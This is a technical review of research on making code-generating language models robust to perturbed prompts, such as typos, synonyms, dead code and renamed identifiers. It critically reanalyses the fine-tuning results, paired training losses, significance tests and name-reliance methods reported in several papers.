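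| Augmented fine-tuning | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Clean fine-tuning raised the score on perturbed prompts by 20.1 percentage points, although the models had seen none of the perturbations in training. Augmented fine-tuning raised it by another 0.5 points, less than one problem out of 161, and lowered the score on clean prompts by 1.0 point. Without clean fine-tuning as a control, the whole 20.6-point gain would have looked like an effect of the perturbed data.

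Code quality also improved with fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues graded samples of the generated programs with Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style. Fine-tuned models averaged 6.67 out of 10, compared with 6.00 for base models, and the kind and amount of perturbation in the training data again made little difference. They concluded that fine-tuning itself was the main cause of the improvement in quality, and their pass rates support the same conclusion about robustness.

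The amount of training could explain much of the difference from CodeParrot, although the two experiments also differ in their models, data and perturbations. Thousands of updates on instructions from many tasks may teach a model to cope with varied wording, even without added typos.

### Why the base models failed so badly

The base models' scores fell more than other results would suggest. CodeGen-2B scored 14.3% on clean prompts and 4.7% on perturbed ones, a relative drop of 67%. Wang and colleagues had tested the same model on HumanEval with the same nine perturbations. The worst-case relative drops for individual perturbations ranged from −4% to 43% and averaged 22%. The drop reached 65% only across all of ReCode's description perturbations together.

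The kind of perturbation also mattered surprisingly little. StarCoderBase-1B solved 15.3% of the clean problems, but 2.3% with character-level changes, 2.9% with word-level changes and 3.4% with sentence-level changes. This suggests that the wording was not the main difficulty, because a change of tense should then do much less harm than scrambled letters.

The cause may instead be the prompt's layout. If the procedure that inserted the altered text also changed line breaks or indentation, for example, that might have made the base models fail, and instruction tuning might have made them less sensitive to such changes. Layout had a large effect in an earlier study by the same group, *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025), which gave CodeLlama-7B HumanEval prompts that already contained part of the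 solution. Changing only the tabs and spaces used for indentation raised the model's score from 19% to 56%. The same change raised its MBPP score from 21% to 50%.

The two studies also report different scores for CodeLlama on ordinary HumanEval prompts, about 5% in 2025 and nearly 29% in 2026. Since the model and benchmark were the same, apart from three omitted problems, the difference must come mostly from how the researchers presented the prompts or processed the answers.

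In a sample of CodeGen-2B's programs, Pylint found eight syntax errors before fine-tuning and none after either clean or augmented fine-tuning. This is a little more evidence that fine-tuning fixed problems other than misunderstanding reworded tasks, since a model that misunderstood a task would normally write valid code for the wrong one.

Liu and colleagues' 2025 tests also included Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The same nine perturbations lowered its HumanEval score by 0% to 17%, and by 9% on average. That average is close to the augmented models' 8.2% in 2026, although Llama 3 is also a stronger model to begin with.

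All of this evidence is indirect. The base models solved some clean problems, so their scores cannot have fallen because they were generally unable to follow the format. For formatting to explain the drop, the perturbed prompts would have to differ from the clean ones in layout as well as wording. A simple control would be to run the original descriptions through the same insertion procedure with their wording unchanged. If the base models still failed, the 78.2% drop would be weak evidence of description bias, and only the comparison between clean and augmented fine-tuning would be informative.

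### When a worse model has a better relative drop

That comparison looks more favourable to augmentation when the measure is the relative drop, which fell from 12.8% to 8.2%. But the relative drop can improve without any gain on perturbed prompts. It equals one minus the ratio of the perturbed score to the clean score, so it shrinks if the perturbed score stays the same and the clean score falls. StarCoderBase-1B is an example. After clean fine-tuning it solved 21.3% of clean problems and 17.9% of perturbed ones. After augmented fine-tuning it solved 20.2% and 17.7%. The second model did worse on both, but its relative drop was smaller:

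$$1-\frac{17.9}{21.3}=16.0\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac{17.7}{20.2}=12.4\%$$

The table compares the two kinds of fine-tuning for every model, with the result of clean fine-tuning first in each cell.

| Model | Clean pass@1 | Perturbed pass@1 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 21.3% → 20.2% | 17.9% → 17.7% | 16.0% → 12.4% |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 25.3% → 24.3% | 23.6% → 23.8% | 6.7% → 2.1% |
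| CodeGen-2B | 13.8% → 14.2% | 14.3% → 14.7% | −3.6% → −3.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 35.4% → 33.0% | 25.4% → 29.3% | 28.2% → 11.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B, half precision | 37.9% → 37.5% | 31.3% → 33.0% | 17.4% → 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 51.5% → 50.0% | 45.2% → 42.4% | 12.2% → 15.2% |

Only about half of the improvement comes from higher scores on perturbed prompts. The rest comes from lower scores on clean ones. If each augmented model's drop is measured from the clean score it would have had after clean fine-tuning, the average relative drop is 10.7% instead of 8.2%.

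The measure also exaggerates small gaps when a model solves few problems. CodeGen-2B has negative values because, after clean fine-tuning, it solved slightly more perturbed problems than clean ones. The gap is half a percentage point, or less than one problem, but the relative change is 3.6%. Liu and colleagues don't regard this as extra robustness, since a robust model's score should hardly change in either direction. The perturbed pass rate is a better guide to what a user would gain.

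By that measure, the benefit of augmentation comes entirely from CodeLlama. Its perturbed score rose by 3.9 points at full precision and 1.7 points at half precision. Across the other four models, the score fell by 0.6 points on average.

CodeLlama also had an unusual training recipe, with five passes through the data and a learning rate fifty times higher than the others'. After clean fine-tuning, it had the largest relative drops of the group. This heavy training may have fitted the model too closely to the wording of the clean instructions, leaving more for training on perturbed prompts to correct. The experiment does not test this, since the other models used different settings.

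DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the models, did worse on every measure with augmented fine-tuning than with clean fine-tuning. Its clean score fell by 1.5 points and its perturbed score by 2.8, or about four and a half problems. The researchers describe its robustness gains as smaller than those of other models. That is true relative to the base model, whose perturbed score was only 20.2%, but relative to clean fine-tuning, robustness fell. This result contradicts the paper's summary that training on perturbed data consistently improves robustness over both the base models and clean fine-tuning.

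One possible explanation is that a stronger model already handles most noisy instructions, so the noise mainly makes the training data worse. The fine-tuning method may also explain the difference. The two models whose scores on perturbed prompts fell, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoderBase-1B, had all their weights updated. The others used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA limits how far a model can change, which might protect it from poor training data. But the pattern could be a coincidence, since there were few models and none was fine-tuned both ways.

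### How much perturbed data to use

The averages above come from datasets in which every instruction was perturbed. Liu and colleagues also tried perturbing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the instructions, drawing three random samples for each share. They judged 50% to 70% to be the best range. Robustness improved less when the share was below 30%. Scores on clean prompts fell by less than five points as the share rose from 0% to 100%.

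The largest reported improvement was for CodeLlama-7B, whose relative drop fell by 19.6 with 70% perturbed data. The paper describes this once as a relative reduction and once as a reduction in percentage points. From a starting value of 28.2%, a relative reduction of 19.6% leaves about 22.7%, while a fall of 19.6 points leaves 8.6%. Training on fully perturbed data gave 11.2%, so if 70% was better than full perturbation, the 19.6 must be in percentage points.

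The best range is uncertain. Robustness did not rise steadily with the share of perturbed data, and for CodeGen-2B it hardly changed beyond 50%. The paper also reports in one place that robustness improves further at 90% and in another that it levels off after 70%. The researchers compared the shares on the same HumanEval problems they used to report the results, so the best-scoring range may partly reflect chance. They also judged robustness by the relative drop, so a mixture could look better just because it lowered the clean score. Keeping some unaltered instructions is still a sensible precaution, because full perturbation lowered the clean scores of five of the six models.

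In another experiment, the researchers varied the dataset from a quarter to three times its original size, keeping 60% of the instructions perturbed. They describe that share as the best trade-off, although it was not among the shares they had tested. Doubling the data to about 60,000 examples reduced the relative drop by roughly 25% to 35% in four of the six models, without much effect on clean scores. Tripling it brought little further benefit and sometimes lowered scores, except for CodeGen-2B, which kept improving.

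These reductions are percentages of an already small drop. StarCoderBase-1B's relative drop fell by 27.4% when the data doubled. If the drop started near the 12.4% in the table, it ended at about 9%, a difference of roughly one more HumanEval problem solved.

Training on a quarter or half of the data did more harm, lowering clean scores by 15% to 25% and raising relative drops by 20% to 40%. The researchers attribute this to too little variety in the perturbations, but the fall in clean scores suggests that the models had too little instruction tuning. A larger dataset also means more updates if the number of passes stays the same. The original collection has only 30,087 tasks, so the doubled set probably contains many of them twice in different wording. The experiment has no clean datasets of matching sizes, so it cannot show whether perturbed examples help more than additional ordinary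 ones.

### What the significance tests compare

Liu and colleagues' most impressive statistic comes from comparing the relative drops of base and fine-tuned models in 120 pairs. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other, gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²¹. Every fine-tuned model did better than its base model. But clean fine-tuning produces the same contrast, so the result shows that fine-tuning helps but not whether perturbations add anything. The pairs are also not independent, because all 120 come from six base models, with twenty pairs per model.

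Other tests do compare the two kinds of fine-tuning. Grouped by the type of perturbation in the test prompts, with 24 pairs in each group, the results favour augmentation. The p-values are 0.025 for word-level changes, 0.049 for sentence-level changes and 0.014 for the mixture. For character-level changes, the paper prints 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is impossible for an exact test of this size. If perturbations had no effect, each of the 24 differences would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance that all of them would go in the same direction is

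$$\frac{2}{2^{24}}\approx 1.2\times10^{-7}$$

No exact two-sided p-value can be smaller than that. The test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, so the exponent is probably a misprint. The corrected value is still significant, and it is the only one of the four that would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The researchers did not apply this correction, arguing that all the tests address the same hypothesis.

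When they grouped the pairs by training data instead, character-level, word-level and mixed training all gave p-values below 0.005, while sentence-level training gave 0.46. But these groups also reuse models, since each set of 24 pairs comes from six base models and each clean fine-tuned model appears in several pairs. The test treats the pairs as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

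The comparison that matches the main results uses mixed perturbations in both training and testing. It has six pairs, one for each base model, and a p-value of 0.16. The researchers point to the large effect size and attribute the p-value to the small sample, and six pairs can indeed never give a p-value below 0.03. But this test also uses the relative drop. The same test on the perturbed pass rates in the table above gives a p-value of about 0.47.

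Differences for individual models are also uncertain. Wang's rule of thumb for evaluation noise gives a standard error of roughly 3.5 points when comparing two models that each solve about 27% of 161 problems. CodeLlama's gain of 3.9 points is barely larger than that, and DeepSeek-Coder's loss of 2.8 points is within the noise for its own score. Liu and colleagues repeated some training runs with five random seeds and report only minor variation, but they don't give the figures, so the average gain of 0.5 points may be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe.

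## Training losses that compare original and altered code

In augmented fine-tuning, each altered prompt is a separate training example, so the model gets no signal that two prompts are versions of the same task. Liu and colleagues trained models this way and gained little over clean fine-tuning. Other researchers use losses that penalise differences between the model's predictions for the original and altered versions. *CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, gives the fullest account of these losses and compares several on three sizes of the CodeGen model.

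### Changes to ignore and changes to follow

Swapping a word in the description for a synonym doesn't change the correct program, but renaming a variable in half-written code means the rest of the program has to use the new name. For example, the prompt for the HumanEval problem `largest_divisor` may already contain the line `for i in reversed(range(n)):`. If a perturbation renames `i` to `b` and the model continues with `if n % i == 0`, the program crashes.

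Zhang and colleagues call the first kind of change context-free and the second context-sensitive. Let p be the prompt, c the correct completion and T a particular change, and let Cor mean that the assembled function passes its tests. A perturbation is context-free if, for every T it can produce,

$$\text{Cor}\big(T(p)+c\big)$$

It is context-sensitive if the old completion fails and a completion with the same change succeeds:

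$$\text{Cor}\big(T(p)+T(c)\big)\quad\text{and not}\quad\text{Cor}\big(T(p)+c\big)$$

A model f is robust to the perturbation if Cor(T(p) + f(T(p))) holds for every T. Under this definition, any correct program counts, even if it differs from the one the model writes for p. Some of the losses below are stricter because they push the model towards the same predictions for the original and altered code.

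The researchers treat function renaming as context-sensitive, but that label doesn't always fit. The body of `largest_divisor` never mentions the function's own name, so the original completion still works after a renaming. Whether a change is context-sensitive matters more in the training data, where other code may call the renamed function.

### Matching the two versions token by token

To build a training pair, Zhang and colleagues applied up to two random ReCode perturbations to a piece of real code. They then marked every token in both versions as unperturbed (U), changed by a context-free perturbation (F) or changed by a context-sensitive one (S). Here is a small example, in which one perturbation renames `i` to `b` and another splits the line with a backslash:

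| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `for` | `i` | `in` | `nums` | `:` | |
| Mark | U | S | U | U | U | |
| Perturbed | `for` | `b` | `\` | `in` | `nums` | `:` |
| Mark | U | S | F | U | U | U |

The unperturbed tokens are at positions 0, 2, 3 and 4 in the original and at 0, 3, 4 and 5 in the altered version. Both versions have the same number of these tokens in the same order, so they can be matched one to one. The model's prediction of `in` after `for i` is then paired with its prediction of `in` after `for b \`. Matching by position alone would pair `in` with the backslash.

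### The losses

The starting point is the ordinary language-modelling loss for a piece of code x with n tokens:

$$L(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Mouselinos and colleagues counted only the tokens of the solution. This loss counts all tokens, including those in comments and descriptions.

Plain data augmentation replaces some of the originals with their altered versions $\tilde{x}$. For each example j in a batch, a random variable $a_j$ is 1 with probability 25% and 0 otherwise:

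$$L_{\text{DA}}=\sum_j\Big[a_j\,L(\tilde{x}^j)+(1-a_j)\,L(x^j)\Big]$$

Because the loss covers every token, it also trains the model to produce typos and useless code. Masking removes the tokens marked F from the sum, so that the model reads them but does not learn to write them:

$$L(\tilde{x},\tilde{m})=-\sum_{i:\,\tilde{m}_i\neq F}\log p(\tilde{x}_i\mid \tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_{i-1})$$

Tokens marked S stay in, since the model should learn to write `b` after a renaming.

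Masked batch augmentation keeps every original and adds altered versions of about a quarter of them to the same batch. Each update then draws on both members of a pair:

$$L_{\text{MBA}}=\sum_j\Big[L(x^j)+a_j\,L(\tilde{x}^j,\tilde{m}^j)\Big]$$

Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's predictions, using a method adapted from image classification. The original method, from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), penalises the squared difference between a classifier's raw scores, or logits, for an image and for a version altered to fool it. It did not withstand strong attacks on the large ImageNet dataset, but its gains on smaller datasets held up, according to *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019).

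CodeFort's version compares probabilities instead of raw scores. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

Suppose the model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% in the original code, but 50% each in the altered code. The divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. With $u_i$ and $\tilde{u}_i$ as the matching positions of the unperturbed tokens, the pairing loss is

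$$L_{\text{ALP}}=\sum_j\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p(\cdot\mid \tilde{x}^j_{<\tilde{u}_i})\,\Big\|\,p(\cdot\mid x^j_{<u_i})\Big)$$

Training changes only the predictions for the altered code, using the predictions for the original code as the target. If an original prediction is wrong, the loss still trains the model to match it on the altered code. Restricting the loss to cases where the original prediction was correct did not help in the researchers' tests.

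The last ingredient is name dropout, which hides 10% of the occurrences of variable and function names from the model's attention, so it must predict the code that follows without reading them. A KL term keeps its predictions close to those it makes with all names visible. Writing Dp(x) for the code with the hidden names,

$$L_{\text{ALPD}}=\sum_j\sum_i\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid \text{Dp}(x^j)_{<u_i})\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid x^j_{<u_i})\big)+D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid \text{Dp}(\tilde{x}^j)_{<\tilde{u}_i})\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid \tilde{x}^j_{<\tilde{u}_i})\big)\Big]$$

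Of all the losses, this one aims most directly at name bias. The full method adds $L_{\text{MBA}}$, $L_{\text{ALP}}$ and $L_{\text{ALPD}}$ with equal weights.

### Results for three sizes of CodeGen

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the Python versions of CodeGen with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters on The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code. They tested the models on ReCode's versions of all 1,138 HumanEval and MBPP problems, with ten random variants for each perturbation. The scores below are averages over four classes of perturbation: changes to descriptions, function names, code syntax and code format.

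| Model | Score | No fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Plain augmentation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | Clean pass@1 | 21.9% | 23.7% | 24.1% | 24.7% |
| 350M | Robust pass rate | 4.3% | 7.5% | 10.6% | 12.5% |
| 2B | Clean pass@1 | 38.1% | 39.6% | 38.8% | 38.3% |
| 2B | Robust pass rate | 11.7% | 16.7% | 22.9% | 23.2% |
| 6B | Clean pass@1 | 44.3% | 47.3% | 45.3% | 45.5% |
| 6B | Robust pass rate | 13.7% | 20.2% | 28.1% | 29.6% |

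The full method raised the robust pass rate by an average of 7.0 points over clean fine-tuning, but augmentation alone accounts for 5.7 of them. The larger models also solved fewer problems on clean prompts. When the prompt contained no code, the 6-billion-parameter model solved 40.1% of problems after clean fine-tuning and 37.9% after the full method, a loss of about 25 problems.

The full method beat plain augmentation by 1.9 points on the smallest model, 0.3 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.5 on the largest, so the benefit does not follow a simple trend with size. The training runs also differed greatly in length. The smallest model trained for about 266,000 steps on batches of 512 examples, while the 2-billion-parameter model trained for 10,000 steps and the largest for 5,000, both on batches of 256.

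The classes behave very differently. These are robust pass rates averaged over the three models:

| Prompt class | No fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Plain augmentation | Full method | Gain of full method over clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 9.15% | 14.06% | 15.19% | 17.35% | 3.29 points |
| Function name | 9.06% | 15.02% | 15.48% | 15.90% | 0.88 points |
| Code syntax | 1.65% | 2.16% | 19.70% | 20.10% | 17.94 points |
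| Code format | 19.82% | 27.92% | 31.75% | 33.60% | 5.68 points |

Ordinary training on more code added 4.9 points for descriptions and 6.0 for function names, more than the full method added beyond that. This agrees with the experiments of Liu and colleagues, in which clean fine-tuning had a much larger effect.

The special losses gained the most over plain augmentation on descriptions, where the 2.2-point improvement was statistically significant for all three models. Almost all of the improvement was on synonyms. Across the three models, the share of problems solved under every synonym variant was 15.5% after clean fine-tuning, 16.9% after plain augmentation and 19.1% after the full method. For the two larger models, scores under back-translation and changes of tense fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points compared with clean fine-tuning.

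Some of the synonyms are poor. In one MBPP problem, "have" became "induce" and "given" became "yield", so the altered description refers to tuples "which induce all element divisible by k from the yield list". The 6-billion-parameter model solved this version after the full method but not after clean fine-tuning. It may have inferred the meaning from the rest of the sentence, but the worked examples and the function's name, `find_tuples`, also hint at the answer. The experiment does not show whether the model relies less on individual words or more on the other hints.

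The result for function names is even weaker. The gain over clean fine-tuning was not significant for the two larger models, and the full method scored lower than clean fine-tuning in nine of the 18 combinations of model and function-name perturbation. The paper gives the example of a function renamed `remOve_dIrty_cHarS`, which the 6-billion-parameter model completed correctly only after training with the full method. Over the whole benchmark, however, that model's score on randomly capitalized function names fell from 27.0% to 26.8%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that function-name perturbations were too rare in the training data, which may be true. ReCode is also a weak test of dependence on names, because its altered names are still readable.

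### Dead code and the syntax gain

The 17.94-point gain on syntax comes from a narrow range of perturbations. The table again averages results across the three models, and each row gives the share of problems solved under all ten variants of one perturbation.

| Syntax perturbation | Clean fine-tuning | Plain augmentation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert dead code | 3.0% | 29.3% | 31.6% |
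| Insert dead code on the last line | 12.5% | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| Exchange for and while loops | 40.4% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Swap operands | 41.3% | 40.6% | 41.3% |
| Rename a variable, name suggested by a model | 40.1% | 39.0% | 39.7% |
| Rename a variable, generic name | 38.9% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| Rename a variable, random name | 27.8% | 28.0% | 27.5% |

Only the scores in the dead-code rows changed. Because ReCode scores the worst case, the class score could be no higher than the 3.0% in the first row. Once training had raised that figure, the limit became the 27.5% score for random variable names, which the full method did not improve.

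One example shows why dead code does so much damage. The function `test_distinct` should return True if all the numbers in a list are different. The prompt contains the start of the solution, a line that checks whether removing duplicates leaves the length unchanged. The perturbation inserts `if False:` beneath that line, followed by `return True`, which never runs. After clean fine-tuning, the 6-billion-parameter model wrote only `return False`, as if the inserted code had already handled the True case. After training with the full method, it wrote both return statements correctly.

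This fix is useful for a coding assistant, but it has little to do with name, description or example bias. The model had relied on a misleading piece of code, and a few thousand training steps with similar pieces taught it not to. Plain augmentation achieved nearly all of this improvement without comparing predictions.

### What each loss contributed

Zhang and colleagues also added the losses one at a time to the 350-million-parameter model. They ran separate experiments for context-free and context-sensitive perturbations, so the starting scores differ.

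| Addition | Robust pass rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 10.64% | 11.10% |
| Batch augmentation | 10.48% | 11.01% |
| Logit pairing | 11.01% | 11.48% |
| Name dropout | 10.75% | 10.94% |
| Contrastive loss on whole sequences, alone | 7.52% | 7.79% |
| Contrastive loss on whole sequences, with logit pairing | 11.48% | 11.51% |
| Contrastive loss on tokens | 11.48% | 11.18% |
| Contrastive loss on names | 10.75% | 10.87% |

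Most of these steps add less than half a point, or about five problems per class. The paper gives one score per variant, without the spread between training runs, and the researchers picked the final design by its score on the same benchmark. The ranking of the losses is therefore much less certain than the benefit of the full method.

Masking was meant to keep the model from learning to write typos and dead code, which should have raised its score on clean prompts. That score instead fell from 24.10% to 23.77%, while the robust pass rate rose.

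Name dropout raised the overall average slightly, but under changed function names the robust pass rate fell from 8.56% to 8.37%. Hiding the same number of tokens of any kind gave a rate of 8.73%. These differences are tiny and provide no evidence that hiding names made the model less dependent on the function's name.

### Why contrastive learning added so little

Contrastive learning pulls the representations of matching items together and pushes those of other items apart. In CodeFort's whole-sequence version, each piece of code has a single vector h, the average of the model's last-layer states over all tokens. The loss compares its cosine similarity to the vector of its altered version, $\tilde{h}$, with its similarity to everything else in the batch:

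$$g(h,\tilde{h})=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(h,\tilde{h})/\tau)}{\sum_{h'\neq h}\exp(\cos(h,h')/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ, here 0.05, sets how sharply the loss separates similar vectors from dissimilar ones.

Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing programs by their average vectors is too coarse for a model that must predict a new token after every prefix. Two long programs can have nearly the same average vector even if the model predicts the wrong token immediately after an inserted line. The task is probably also too easy. A program and its altered copy share most of their tokens, so the model can tell them from unrelated programs without learning anything about the alteration. When variables are renamed, a loss that gives the two versions similar vectors also does not teach the model which name to write.

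The same idea works much better for encoders, models that turn a program into a vector for tasks such as search. In *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained four encoders to place a function close to rewritten versions of itself. On rewritten programs, the median gain was 8.1 points in detecting equivalent programs and 3.6 in classifying programs by task. The vector is the output in these tasks, so the loss directly trains what the test measures. He, Xu and colleagues claim robustness only to the kinds of rewrites used in training. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) likewise found that encoders with contrastive pretraining were less vulnerable to renaming and reordering when identifying a program's author.

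CodeFort's finer-grained contrastive losses gave mixed results, although they should suit a generator better. The token-level loss, which treats two prefixes as a match if they end at the same unperturbed token, lowered the robust pass rate in both sets of experiments. The name-level loss, which groups occurrences of the same name and separates different names, helped slightly on its own but not when combined with name dropout.

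### The cost of pairs and of adversarial search

Pairing requires keeping the original and altered versions in memory together. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this doubles the memory needed for the quarter of examples that have a partner and does not change it for the rest. The estimate seems to leave out name dropout, which requires an extra set of predictions for each version.

CodeFort's "adversarial logit pairing" uses random perturbations, despite its name. True adversarial training searches for the change that hurts the current model most. CodeFort rejects this approach because it requires too much computation, and gives the example of CodeAttack, a method that tries replacing individual tokens. For an input of n tokens with l possible substitutes each, CodeAttack needs on the order of n model evaluations at best and nl at worst. A 4,096-token input would therefore need at least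 4,096 evaluations. The 6-billion-parameter model saw 1.28 million examples in training, so attacking just a quarter of them would have taken about 1.3 billion evaluations.

The calculation rules out attacking long inputs throughout training, but some schemes need less compute. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) trained a detector of machine-written code by attacking only 10% of the training set, once, after ordinary training. The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) describes experiments in which pretrained models needed only a few epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. Neither result concerns code generation, where checking whether an attack succeeded also requires running the program, so we don't know how far CodeFort's random changes fall short of attacks found by search.

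### Paired training since CodeFort

Later work uses larger models and tries to avoid CodeFort's dependence on matched pairs of correct programs. *SemRep* (2026), for instance, uses reinforcement learning to reward a code-editing model for generating equivalent variants itself. For general language tasks, *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) similarly fine-tunes a model on each request together with a reworded version.

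The closest successor is ProCURE, which Ren, Hu and colleagues presented in *Improving Code Understanding in Large Language Models through Concept-Aware Consistency Learning* (2025). They asked GPT-5 to rewrite programs in five ways, including flipping if-else branches, reordering independent statements and renaming variables. Automatic checks, with unit tests for uncertain cases, filtered out rewrites that changed a program's behaviour, leaving 33,203 altered programs from 8,285 originals.

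The researchers call their objective a consistency loss, but it does not compare predictions for the two versions. The model trains normally on the original. On the altered version, the loss counts only the tokens that the change affected, marked by $\delta_j=1$:

$$L_{\text{token}}=-\sum_j\delta_j\log p(o^c_j\mid o^c_{<j},i^c)$$

Here $i^c$ is the altered prompt and $o^c$ its correct completion. If the prompt renames a variable, the training signal comes from the places where the completion must use the new name. A second term rewards the model for attending more to changed tokens.

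Ren and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and included CodeFort as a baseline. Their consistency score is the share of problems solved in every version among those solved in at least one. These are the averages over the four models:

| Training | Clean pass@1 | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 31.6% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 49.4% | 33.4% |
| CodeFort | 58.0% | 42.9% |
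| ProCURE | 63.4% | 49.5% |

The choice of loss mattered more here than in CodeFort's own ablations. With the same altered programs but an ordinary loss, the consistency score was 38.3%. The token loss produced most of the further gain, and the attention term added about two points. But the test gives ProCURE an advantage over CodeFort because it uses the five kinds of rewrite ProCURE was trained on. The large gains in clean pass@1 are also puzzling, given that CodeFort's were small. All methods used the same number of training examples, but the paper does not explain how clean fine-tuning reached that number without altered versions. As in CodeFort's syntax class, the changes affect code already in the prompt and leave the descriptions as they were.

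Another approach, which doesn't need a correct program, trains a small set of added weights to move the average middle-layer representation of a perturbed prompt closer to that of the clean prompt. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it as a baseline for an editing method in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*. They applied it to CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using prompts with either typos combined with missing letters, or deleted prepositions. They trained each model on one pair of prompts and then tested it on other prompts with the same kind of change.

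Averaged over the eight settings, the pass rate on perturbed prompts rose from 23.4% to 33.9%, compared with 68.7% on clean prompts. That recovers about a quarter of the drop in pass rate and suggests that matching whole prompts can do more than CodeFort's whole-sequence result implies. But Liu, Yang and colleagues tested only prompts whose pass rate had fallen by at least 30 points. Some prompts cross such a threshold by chance and would score higher if retested without any training, so part of the recovery could be due to chance. The added weights are also active only for perturbed prompts, which a real assistant would first have to identify.

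The newest method, from *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), also needs no clean prompts. It first asks the model to correct a noisy prompt. The model writes 64 programs for the corrected prompt, and the method groups those that have the same structure after variable and function names are replaced with placeholders. A program from the largest group becomes the target. The model then writes 32 programs for the original noisy prompt. Half of each program's reward depends on its textual similarity to the target, and the rest depends on whether the code can be extracted and avoids repetition.

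After 100 updates, pass@1 on noisy prompts rose by an average of 4.0 points for a DeepSeek-Coder model with 1.3 billion parameters, 3.5 points for one with 6.7 billion and 3.0 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. For the smallest model, the average gain was only 1.4 points when the target came from the noisy prompt instead of the corrected one, so the comparison between the two versions seems to matter. The target can be wrong, since no tests check it and many of the 64 programs may share a mistake.

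Yang and colleagues trained the models on the same noisy prompts they used for testing, though without the solutions. Their main comparison does not include a model trained the same way on clean prompts, and in earlier experiments such training produced much of the improvement. Some of the 3-to-4-point gain may therefore come from extra training on the benchmark's problems rather than from better handling of noise.

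## Attempts to train away reliance on identifier names

CodeFort's name dropout made no clear difference when functions were renamed. Reliance on names is hard to correct because names are usually accurate. A function called `sort` normally sorts, so a model that ignored the name would lose useful evidence. Ideally, a model would use names but follow the code or the description when either contradicts a name.

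*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced *HumanEval*, describes a version of Codex that wrote descriptions of finished functions. The model sometimes relied too heavily on a function's name and described a problem unrelated to the code.

### Useful and misleading names

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, showed that names can both help and mislead models. They trained small models to suggest a function's name from its body. Replacing every identifier (the name of a variable or function) with a placeholder such as `VAR_0` cut the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 13% for Java and 30% for Python. But in one case, renaming one variable from `arr` to `f` changed a model's suggestion from "sort" to "open", probably because `f` often stands for a file in functions called `open`.

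Their method, CREAM, tries to keep the help and remove the harm. The model makes three predictions: $Z_f$ from the code without names, $Z_t$ from the names alone, and $Z_k$ from both together. The final score is

$$Z=Z_f+Z_k+(1-\alpha)Z_t$$

The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the names-only prediction to remove. Names still affect the final prediction through $Z_k$, where the model reads them alongside the code.

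To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced identifiers with random ones from the same dataset. With CREAM, the F1 score of CodeBERT, a small pretrained encoder, rose from 17.9 to 26.1 on renamed code, averaged over six programming languages. On normal code it barely changed, from 40.8 to 40.5. Much of the benefit came from the three-way training. On PHP code, the training alone raised the score on renamed code from 23.4 to 31.3, and adding the subtraction raised it to 35.8.

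CREAM suits models that choose a label or a short name. It would be harder to apply to a model that generates code, because such a model has to write the names itself and use them consistently.

### Face/Off

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested larger models and tried to reduce their reliance on names in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*. Their framework, Face/Off, changes the names in a program but leaves its behaviour alone. It has three main conditions:

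- Similar names are close in meaning to the originals.
- Anonymous names are placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`.
- Misleading names come from an unrelated program, the donor. Face/Off matches them to the old names by type and order of appearance.

In the main tests, the researchers renamed only identifiers defined inside the snippet, because renaming a library function could break the code. They also checked that the program's syntax tree was otherwise identical.

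Three of the four main tasks test code understanding: deciding whether a description matches a function, searching for code, and summarising a function in one sentence. They use CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions with descriptions. In the fourth task, a model completes a HumanEval function from its signature and the first lines of a correct solution. The prompt omits the description, so the task does not test what a model does when a name conflicts with the user's request.

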